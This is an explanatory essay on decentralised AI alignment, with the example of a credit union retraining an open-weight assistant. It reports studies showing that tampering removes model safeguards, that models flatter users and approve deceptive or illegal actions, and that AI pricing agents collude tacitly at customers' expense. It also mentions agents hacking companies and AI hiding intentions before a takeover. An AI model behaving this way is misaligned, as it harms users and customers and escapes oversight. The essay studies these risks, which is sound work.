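On this evidence, training the credit union's assistant on 3,000 honest answers from its counsellors is unlikely to turn it against the members, but might make it a little too willing to explain how to hide debts from a lender. The credit union can check by asking the assistant the same awkward questions before and after training. It should use several sets of questions, including some about money, because a model can pass one test and fail another.

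### Removing safeguards on purpose

An owner who sets out to remove a model's safeguards will usually succeed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection against tampering. The study rated each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it helped with harmful requests. After tampering, every model could score above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability.

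Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release. Still, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful, which would make it less useful to a criminal. But a developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and an attacker can respond to it afterwards.

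*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that companies that keep their weights private can add another layer of protection by using separate programs to screen what people ask and what the model answers. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without those programs.

If developers could make their models' values impossible to change, they would stop criminals from retraining them, but they would also hinder decentralised alignment by stopping owners such as Perplexity and the credit union. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square, and a criminal retrains a model to discuss something dangerous. In both cases, the owner overrides the developer's decision about what the model should refuse.

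Limiting what a model knows avoids some of this conflict, because an owner can still change its values. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to share if an owner removes its refusals. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at predicting the unwanted material, using medical text as a stand-in. At 1 billion weights, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered. That is a large improvement, but the model was tiny, and if the original cost is small, a well-funded group might still be able to pay 20 times as much.

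The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer may be able to leave out much of virology, but it would be hard to leave out lying. Removing virology to keep it from terrorists would also take it away from a hospital that wants help with a rare infection.

### Releasing weights in stages

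Thinking Machines accepts much of the objection in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which came out about two weeks after Inkling. It acknowledges that nobody can undo a release and that refusals are a shallow safeguard. It proposes that before each step towards openness, a developer ask whether the model is safe, even after somebody has removed its guardrails, and whether society is ready. Readiness means, for example, that organisations can quickly repair weaknesses in their software and catch attacks in progress.

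Access would then widen in stages. A small group of trusted defenders might use the model first, followed by the public under monitoring. Customers could also fine-tune a copy that stays on the company's computers, as they do with Tinker. The company could release the weights last, and only if the earlier stages had gone well. Each stage gives defenders time to prepare and the company evidence of how people misuse the model.

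Hosted fine-tuning offers most of what the credit union wants. Its assistant would have the counsellors' values in its weights, and the hosting company would still watch for abuse. But hosting is safer because the company can monitor customers and cut them off, and owning the weights was supposed to end that dependence. No technical improvement will fully reconcile the safety objection with the argument about power.

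Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines' own staff tested it for dangerous knowledge and for compliance with harmful requests, including in a test that covered 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested it for general misuse, treatment of vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and attempts to escape human control. The company also fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become in the worst case. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of the open models already available.

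That standard is reasonable for a single release but weak as a general rule. If every developer compares its new model with those already released, each can truthfully say that its model adds little, even as the small additions accumulate and raise the baseline. The company agrees that the comparison isn't enough, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It hasn't yet settled the hardest parts of the plan, which are deciding what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and how to measure whether society is ready.

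Staged release also depends on other developers, because holding back a dangerous model achieves very little if another company releases one just as capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) independently proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Anthropic would make testing compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In a July 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting a ban on open weights but says that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

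### Does wide access help defenders?

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one all-powerful AI, with a "Plural" one, in which nearly everyone has access to many powerful AIs. He favours the plural future, although he expects it to bring accidents and crimes, as the printing press and the internet did. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments, so anyone who wants tight control should have to supply very strong evidence.

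*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that wide access lets people defend themselves. A small company that runs a water system or a website can use a capable AI to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. Naam would also like people to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Current models share errors that would weaken those checks, but a second model could still catch some of what the first one missed.

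The history Naam describes gives good reason to fear a singleton. It is less useful for choosing between a dozen regulated labs and a thousand independent owners, because both divide power. Naam says that competition between several closed labs is much less risky than a monopoly, and that open weights add to this benefit. The main question for decentralised alignment is how much they add. Rod Deyo, a reader, asked Naam to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and argued that diversity isn't automatically good.

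Amodei doubts that access necessarily favours defenders, and biology is his main example. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. In computer security, defenders at least have a chance to run the same tool first, but they must also repair the weaknesses they find. If a thousand organisations run the same faulty program and 900 repair it in time, an attacker still has a hundred targets.

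### One system or a thousand

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, and failures are independent. With 1,000 systems, the chance that none fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

That is 63 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single system.

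Whether this is alarming depends on who gets hurt. Suppose a million people use AI, and each system independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. If a failure hurts only that system's users, the result is the same as for captured owners. With a thousand systems of 1,000 users each, failures hurt 1,000 people a year on average, the same as with a single system, but the chance of everyone being hurt in the same year falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

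If any failure can hurt all million people, many systems are much worse than one. The average number of people hurt rises to about 632,000 a year, while the single system's average is still 1,000. To get the chance of disaster back down to 0.1 per cent, each owner's system would need a failure rate of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the single system's.

In practice, some failures would stay contained and others would spread, and even a small share that spread would change the result. If one failure in 1,000 spreads to everyone, the thousand systems have about a 0.1 per cent chance of a total disaster each year, the same as the single system, and they hurt about 2,000 people a year on average, twice as many as the single system. If one failure in 100 spreads, the yearly chance of total disaster is about 1 per cent. The safety case for many systems therefore depends on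 nearly all failures staying contained.

The risk also depends on whether the systems fail independently. If all 1,000 always failed together, they would be as risky as one system, whether or not harm could spread. When harm can't spread, having many systems makes it less likely that everyone is harmed at once. Shared errors weaken that protection, but they also make it less likely that at least one system will fail.

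The most doubtful assumption is that every system has the same failure rate. A credit union has no safety team and might not notice that its assistant had changed. But central specifications don't guarantee safety either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and Anthropic's tricked people.

Deliberate misuse doesn't fit the calculation well, because it doesn't occur at random among owners. A criminal needs only one sufficiently capable model, however many credit unions use the same one. Amodei makes a related point about proposals to bar American businesses from using Chinese models. He thinks a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. For this kind of risk, the first release of a dangerous model matters far more than the number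 of honest owners who download it.

### Which harms would spread

Many everyday failures are fairly contained. If the credit union's assistant gives bad advice about loans, flatters members into overspending or leaks their details, the harm falls mainly on those members and their families. Other credit unions can carry on and learn from the mistake. But an engineered disease, a cyberattack that spreads by itself, or an AI system that escapes human control could hurt people who never used the model involved.

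Cyberattacks belong in both classes, because a break-in at one shop hurts its customers, while an attack on software that everyone uses could hurt almost anybody. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, and governments then to panic and act long before the internet collapses. Amodei is more worried, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports his warning that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

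Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He notes that most attacks fail and that the median number of deaths in the incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of an attack before it multiplies it by a thousand, so a small attack should come first and provoke a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. His argument has two other weaknesses. The median is a poor guide to the worst case, which is what Amodei fears, and a ban would stop new releases without removing the copies people already had.

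Alexander agrees that waiting for a warning of an AI takeover would be a mistake, because a capable enough AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He still thinks open weights add only limited danger. If the leading closed models are safe, their roughly six-month lead gives people time to prepare for unsafe open ones, and if they aren't safe, the danger comes from the labs first. His argument depends on that lead lasting, and Hugging Face's estimate of it is already shorter, at two to five months. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for plural AI if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

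## Conflict between differently shaped systems

Even if every owner runs a safe system, the overall result could be bad. People whose AIs confirm their views might lose the common ground they need to live together. Systems with opposing values might fail to settle disputes, and a single system might behave erratically if its maker, its owner and its user want different things. All of these problems can be called "fragmentation", but they have different causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

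### Assistants that agree with their users

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) list what might happen if AI models adapted to individuals. They compare a standard model to an off-the-peg suit, which fits people of average build best. They give the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that favoured Western customs when someone asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised model could avoid this, but it could also repeat people's biases back to them. If this happened to enough people, society might split into groups with little in common. Kirk and colleagues didn't test how likely this was, and they warn that the benefits and risks are often hard to separate.

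Later experiments show that flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, does affect people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

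Political opinions can shift too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that, in three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and increased their confidence in those views. Participants preferred these chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. The one-sided choice of facts changed their opinions, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. An assistant could therefore probably be pleasant without making its users more extreme if it gave them facts from both sides.

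An AI often flatters its user more when it has information about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges and gave them to five models as context. When a model also had a profile distilled from the conversations, flattery in personal advice rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1.

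Because users are sometimes right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only when a user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chat with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Models seem to respond partly to the presence of personal conversation, even when it involves someone other than the user.

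None of this requires many owners. A lab's own assistant can store memories and profiles of its users, so one company could use a single set of weights to confirm the opposing opinions of a billion people.

Training a model on what people like can also produce flattery, whether the ratings come from one person or from everybody. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. They used the old ratings to fine-tune two versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one with an adjustment for each person. In blind conversations, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the individual version 5.8 points higher. The fine-tuned models also scored half a point higher for flattery on a scale from 1 to 10.

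Tailoring the model to one person gained only 1.5 points, but the adjustment was tiny, equivalent to placing ten learned tokens before each conversation. A guardian angel trained on everything its owner had written might do better, or it might flatter her more.

How much a system flatters its users also depends on who rates its answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences, focusing on cases where a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. A credit union that trains on members' ratings could probably reduce flattery by choosing its raters carefully and asking them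 to judge whether the advice was sound.

Personalisation by itself may do less harm than people fear. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot by about the same amount. In every group except the one with survey profiles, people ended up less comfortable asking other people for advice. Most of the changes came from repeated use, although we can't infer much about politics from five days of relationship advice.

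Flattery may have a stronger effect than personalisation. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They found that flattering AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

AI can also bring people closer together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults talked to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with a chatbot that shared their party and opinion, one that posed as a member of the other party but agreed with them reduced the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties by about 11 per cent. One that shared their party but disagreed with them reduced the gap by about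 7 per cent, mostly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

People's own opinions didn't change, though, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so few would be likely to choose such a chatbot. A lab can't assume that imposing one on everybody would work, either. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed easier to persuade, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

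The danger to common ground is therefore real and comes mainly from flattery. Decentralised alignment could reduce or increase it. An AI trained to imitate one person could isolate her by repeating her own opinions back to her. If a church or a credit union trains one assistant for all its members, those members still share a source of advice, and any new divisions would be between groups.

### When systems cooperate too well

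Agreement between AI systems is not always good for the public. Sellers earn more if they all charge high prices than if they compete, but any one can gain by undercutting the others. Competition cases usually depend on finding an agreement between the sellers, but AI systems that set prices may keep them high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had AI models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it the prices from the last 20 rounds. With a cost of 1 per unit, competition would lead to a price of about 1.33, while a perfect cartel would charge 2.05. If one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit per round would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's would fall to 0.08, so keeping prices high requires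 every firm to refrain from undercutting the others.

Lee measured collusion with the index

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under competition (0.08) and π_M is the profit under a cartel (0.20). An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means cartel profits. Four copies of Claude scored 0.79, four copies of Gemini 0.72 and four copies of DeepSeek 0.24. Four copies of GPT gained nothing, but only because their prices drifted above even the cartel's level and drove customers away.

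Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets for the models they combined. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently. But Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In that experiment, instructions not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

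Giving the systems different aims seems to work better. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit raised prices to 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 per cent when one agent aimed only for immediate profit, and 7 per cent when one had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices still 21 per cent above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

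This supports decentralised alignment to some extent, since many owners would give their systems different aims. But the aims have to differ on the matter in question. For example, two credit unions may disagree about weddings and still both want to charge more for loans.

Shared good values don't guarantee that a group of AI agents will behave well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents did, but performed worse on ethical criteria. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues (2026), agents shared a cooperative goal, but private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and get worse results as a group.

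The choice of model can also affect how much AIs cooperate. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put different models in the same network with the same incentives and got markedly different levels of cooperation. So knowing how alike a group of AIs are isn't enough to predict whether they will cooperate, or at whose expense.

### Two agents and one river

A firm can set its own price, but some decisions have a single outcome that everyone must accept. Suppose a farmers' cooperative and an anglers' club jointly own a small reservoir. Each has trained an AI agent to look after its interests, and the gates move only if both agents agree. In July there are 100 units of water to divide between the fields and the river. The farmers' agent has learned to insist on at least 70 units, because the crops fail with less. The anglers' agent has learned to insist on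 at least 40, because trout die in warm, shallow water.

The two demands add up to 110, so no division meets both. Telling each owner to follow its own values doesn't help, because both agents are already doing that. Borrowers who want different kinds of advice can use different assistants, but the river can't be high for one owner and low for the other. If neither agent gives way, the gates stay shut and both sides lose.

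When no division would satisfy both sides, one side has to accept less, however capable the agents are. Fine-tuning may make that harder, because the firmness that helps a trained character withstand manipulation could also make it a stubborn negotiator. The agents would need to be able to tell which demands the people they represent would give up, and to ask when unsure, as a good human negotiator does.

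Differences in values can also make a deal easier. Suppose neither side has a fixed minimum, and there are another 100 units to divide in October, when the trout are about to spawn. The farmers value each unit of July water at 3 points and October water at 1, while the anglers value them the other way round. If they split the water equally in both months, each side gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 points. If the farmers take all of July's water and the anglers all of October's, each side gets 300.

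If the anglers also cared most about July, the total would be 400 points however they divided the water, so one side could gain only if the other lost. Two farmers' cooperatives with identical priorities would have the same problem. The systems conflict when they seek the same water, and giving them the same values can make that more likely.

Even the good deal could fail, because the farmers get their water first and could then refuse to open the gates in October. The anglers' agent should agree in July only if something will hold the farmers to their promise.

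### Three influences on one model

A customised model can also face conflicting demands. Suppose a member of the credit union writes that she has always been careful with money and is sure she can afford the £8,000 loan, but her figures show that she can't. The base model may lean towards personal freedom, the counsellors have trained the assistant to respect family obligations, and the member wants it to say yes. All three favour the loan, but none is a reason to think she can repay it. Another member with the same figures who called herself a worrier might get the opposite answer.

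Researchers have measured parts of this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge's scores of its answers. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. They tested user profiles separately, so their results don't show whether a supportive owner and a confident user would together produce more flattery than either alone.

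A user can also change a model's political stance without asking it to change. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested separately the effects of stating an opinion and of mentioning only an identity, and found that the model's stance shifted with what users disclosed. When a user mentions only an identity, the model has to infer their views from it, so its answer may reflect a stereotype. Jain and colleagues found that political explanations moved towards the user's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred users' views at least roughly correctly for 71 per cent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent.

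The base model's character can also return after an owner retrains it. For example, a compressed copy of Perplexity's retrained R1 again refused to discuss censored topics.

These results show that an owner can't treat a model's values as settled once training ends. They don't show how often a model's base character, its specification and its users' wishes together make it contradict itself, or whether this happens more often in independently owned models than in labs' models, which are subject to the same three influences.

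The assistant can be brisk with one member and gentle with another, but its answer on whether £8,000 is affordable shouldn't depend on how confident the member sounds. The credit union can test this by asking the same question, with identical figures, in the voices of several invented members and comparing the answers.

### Keeping the peace without agreement

Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025) that disagreement is normal, and that alignment should aim to manage conflict through stable conventions that people can keep while still disagreeing. They reject the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics given enough discussion under ideal conditions. They also challenge an assumption behind much of the worry about conflict, that people with different values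 would be better off if they came to agree.

The farmers and anglers, for example, can disagree about what a river is for, but they need a rule, such as giving farmers priority in July and anglers priority in October. Each side also has to expect the other to follow it. AI agents with different values could follow such a rule too.

This is a good reply to the claim that differing systems must end up fighting, but a convention can be stable without being fair. If the farmers had always controlled the gates, a custom of leaving the river almost dry could last for generations. Conventions also tend to develop through repeated dealings, but two newly trained agents may have to make an important decision before they have dealt with each other.

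elsiejang1, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, reports a more optimistic argument by Beren Millidge. Many people expect competing AIs to give up every shared value that puts them at a disadvantage. Millidge answers that billions of years of competition in nature have produced great variety and a lot of cooperation. When one strategy becomes too common, others can profit by specialising against it, and animals that cooperate often do better than loners. AI agents might develop similar habits if their resources were limited and growing larger brought diminishing returns.

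Those conditions may not hold, since the largest AI systems may keep gaining from size. Nature has also produced parasites, and cooperation within a group often helps it defeat another group. In Lee's experiment, four copies of Claude cooperated very well with each other, but at their customers' expense. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is weak evidence about cooperation between different systems because, as elsiejang1 points out, most of its agents are copies of the same Claude model.

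### How many people should hold power?

If some diversity of values is useful and too much is dangerous, there may be a best amount. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how many people should share power after a period of very rapid AI progress, if the only aim is to reach a future close to the best possible one. The estimate is about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people, provided that they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

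The main model is a hypothetical auction of the resources of space. Most power-holders are "easygoers", who want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who would use those galaxies in the best possible way, and a few are "rivals", who want them for something incompatible. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the other two groups, so the value of the future is B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals.

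Suppose each power-holder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. With N power-holders, the expected value is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival, and the fraction in front is the bodhisattvas' expected share if it does. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 9 per cent of the maximum with 1,000 power-holders, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with 100,000. Adding more power-holders after that hardly raises the expected value.

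Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses: the chance that a person is strongly committed to doing good, the chance that they reflect in the right way, and the chance that they start from the right intuitions. The result could be anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

A second model concerns goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets 1 point from a unit of resources spent on their own favourite project, and m points from a unit that anyone spends on a shared one. If N people each give a unit to the shared project, each gets N × m points, so the deal is worthwhile once N reaches 1/m, which is 1,000 people if m is one thousandth. Forethought guesses that m lies between one millionth and 1, so adding people could help until there are about a million.

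According to the essay, power-holders would also probably think better about their values if they had equals who disagreed with them. A lone dictator might hear only from flatterers, human or AI. Most of this benefit would come from increasing the number of power-holders from one to between ten and a hundred. Increasing it further, up to about 10,000, could help by including people who champion rare but important values.

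On the other side are "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything. If each power-holder has a probability d of being one, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − d − p − q)ᴺ].

Having more power-holders now raises the chance of including a destroyer as well as a bodhisattva. Forethought guesses that d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and finds that the best number of power-holders is then about 10,000. That figure averages over very different possibilities, so the table gives the number that maximises the formula for several rates, all within Forethought's ranges and with p equal to q.

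| Bodhisattvas, and also rivals | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 | Destroyers 1 in 1 million | Destroyers 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 260 | 490 | 720 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 27,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,900 | 550,000 | 2.7 million |

The best number varies by a factor of about 10,000 depending on guesses that nobody knows how to check, and Forethought acknowledges this sensitivity. It thinks a single destroyer is unlikely to have that much power. It also thinks the best number is probably above its estimated range, because its models leave out fairness and the illegitimate ways small groups take power.

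The assumption that power-holders differ is just as important. Suppose 10,000 of them fall into 100 groups, and everyone in a group has the same values. The model then has only 100 independent chances of finding a bodhisattva. With p and q at 1 in 10,000, the expected value falls from 43 per cent to about 1 per cent. A similar fall could occur if 10,000 owners all built their AI systems on the same few base models.

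The models also leave out the kind of deadlock possible at the reservoir. Forethought mentions conflict and poor coordination as costs of diversity, but calculates only the risk from destroyers. In the models, the auction runs smoothly, and the shared projects depend on huge numbers of people being able to make a deal. If people can't make or enforce deals, adding more of them could make things worse.

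These power-holders are also not the same as owners of AI systems. A credit union with a retrained model has no say over distant galaxies and very little over its own country. We therefore can't use the estimate to work out how many organisations should train their own AI. Its most robust result is that a handful of power-holders is too few, since even the lowest figure in the table is in the hundreds.

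## Shared minimum rules with local choice

The farmers and the anglers can hold different values, but they need a shared rule about the water. Most proposals for governing AI likewise fall between a single specification for every system and none at all. Many rely on shared minimum rules, a short list of limits that every system must keep, whatever else its owner changes. The list might forbid helping anyone make a biological weapon, for example, but leave owners to decide how their systems discuss weddings.

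The table compares four kinds of proposal.

| Proposal | Who sets the common rules | What stays open | Who can object | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public input to one specification | The developer, after asking the public | Only what the specification allows | Participants, but the developer decides | The developer retrains or withdraws the model |
| One model that adapts to many values | The developer | Users choose among the views on offer | Users, by complaining or switching | The developer retrains or withdraws the model |
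| Several overlapping authorities | Professional bodies, regulators and communities, each in its own area | Whatever those bodies leave alone | Members, users and other authorities | The owner may lose a licence, insurance or customers |
| Groups that negotiate their values | Whoever lists the values and options | Each group's priorities | Anyone, by leaving the group | Nothing, unless an outside body steps in |

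### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans wrote principles for Anthropic, was an early test of whether ordinary people could write rules for a model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) says the company sought a roughly representative sample of adults. The exercise used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to agree or disagree with. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), it produced 75 principles, which overlapped by about 50 per cent with Anthropic's own list. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. Anthropic was not obliged to keep any of the public's rules and kept only one.

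OpenAI's later survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), did change a specification in use. Participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

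Researchers and AI models turned these gaps into proposals. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, and were less willing to change rules higher in the chain of command. Nobody checked with the participants that the new wording matched what they meant. The 80 per cent figure is also less independent than it looks, because OpenAI chose the requests and its own model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges these limits.

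Taiwan's alignment assemblies have had more effect. Audrey Tang describes one on deepfake investment scams in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister and helped build the system, so this is an insider's account. The organisers sent out 200,000 text messages, then brought together 447 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, at 44 online tables of about ten people. AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals, one of which was to make platforms jointly liable for victims' full losses. The final package won more than 85 per cent support, and legislators passed amendments within months.

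That assembly's rules covered advertising platforms, not an AI model's values, but they were binding because a legislature had adopted them. Tang suggests that an AI developer could bind itself similarly by promising in advance to adopt an assembly's code of conduct if the process met agreed standards.

Peter and Devlin argue that without something of that kind, participation doesn't redistribute power. If the people who control a model also run the consultation, consulting more people can't remove their control. They cite earlier work warning that public participation can strengthen a company by giving it some political legitimacy while it keeps the model. This criticism fits both labs' exercises well, but it fits Taiwan's assembly less well because the companies affected by the assembly's decision weren't the ones who decided what to do with it.

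### One question, three answers

A developer can avoid imposing one answer by building a model that gives several. Laukkonen and colleagues describe three forms of pluralistic alignment that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. Each would handle the member's question about borrowing £8,000 for her daughter's wedding differently.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model might give her the reasons some people would borrow, such as a wedding's importance to the whole family, and the reasons others would hold a smaller party or save for another year.

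A steerable model answers from a perspective that somebody has selected. Suppose a user asks about borrowing money for a wedding. If she has chosen a perspective that puts family first, the model treats the wedding as settled and works out the repayments. With one that is wary of debt, the model begins by suggesting a smaller party.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it. Suppose half the town would borrow, 30 per cent would hold a smaller party and 20 per cent would wait. If 100 members asked the same question, each would get one of these answers at random, with about 50 advised to borrow, 30 to cut the guest list and 20 to wait.

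That makes a distributional model a poor adviser, though it could help a council predict how the town would react to a new policy. Peter and Devlin similarly favour an Overton pluralistic model for a chatbot that informs voters, because a chatbot steered by each voter's own leanings could become an echo chamber. They prefer a steerable model for video game characters, since each character needs a consistent point of view.

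All three forms still need someone to decide centrally which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users can select, or which population to copy. For the voters' chatbot, Peter and Devlin suggest that democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a group of political parties could choose the sources. A new party that the established parties considered unreasonable would have reason to worry about the last option.

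Local choice also has technical limits. Besides the narrowing effect of preference training, Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to steer models towards particular groups' views have had limited success. A design called Modular Pluralism connects a general model to several small ones, each trained to represent a community. The developer can add a community without retraining the general model. The design comes close to decentralised alignment if the communities own their small models, but whoever runs the general model can still disconnect the small ones.

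### Several authorities at once

Laukkonen and colleagues would divide the authority itself. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation without state control or private ownership. She called an arrangement polycentric if it had several overlapping centres of authority.

In their version, a community would write its own norms and apply them to a model as an add-on. Members who disagreed could copy the add-on, change it and leave. Charities and companies could also offer add-ons. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, for example. Governments would define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check that systems met them. Arbitrators would handle disputes between agents with different values, and standing teams, similar to the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, would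 keep testing how agents behaved.

For the credit union, an association of credit unions might write norms for advice about debt, an independent auditor might test the assistant, and a financial regulator might hear complaints. A member who thought the assistant had pushed her into a loan could turn to several bodies, and no single body would control everything the assistant told her. But the bodies may contradict each other, and a small owner has to satisfy all of them. A credit union, unlike a large lab, probably can't afford a compliance department. Laukkonen and colleagues also acknowledge that few arrangements of this kind have existed at scale, so the case for them rests mainly on analogy.

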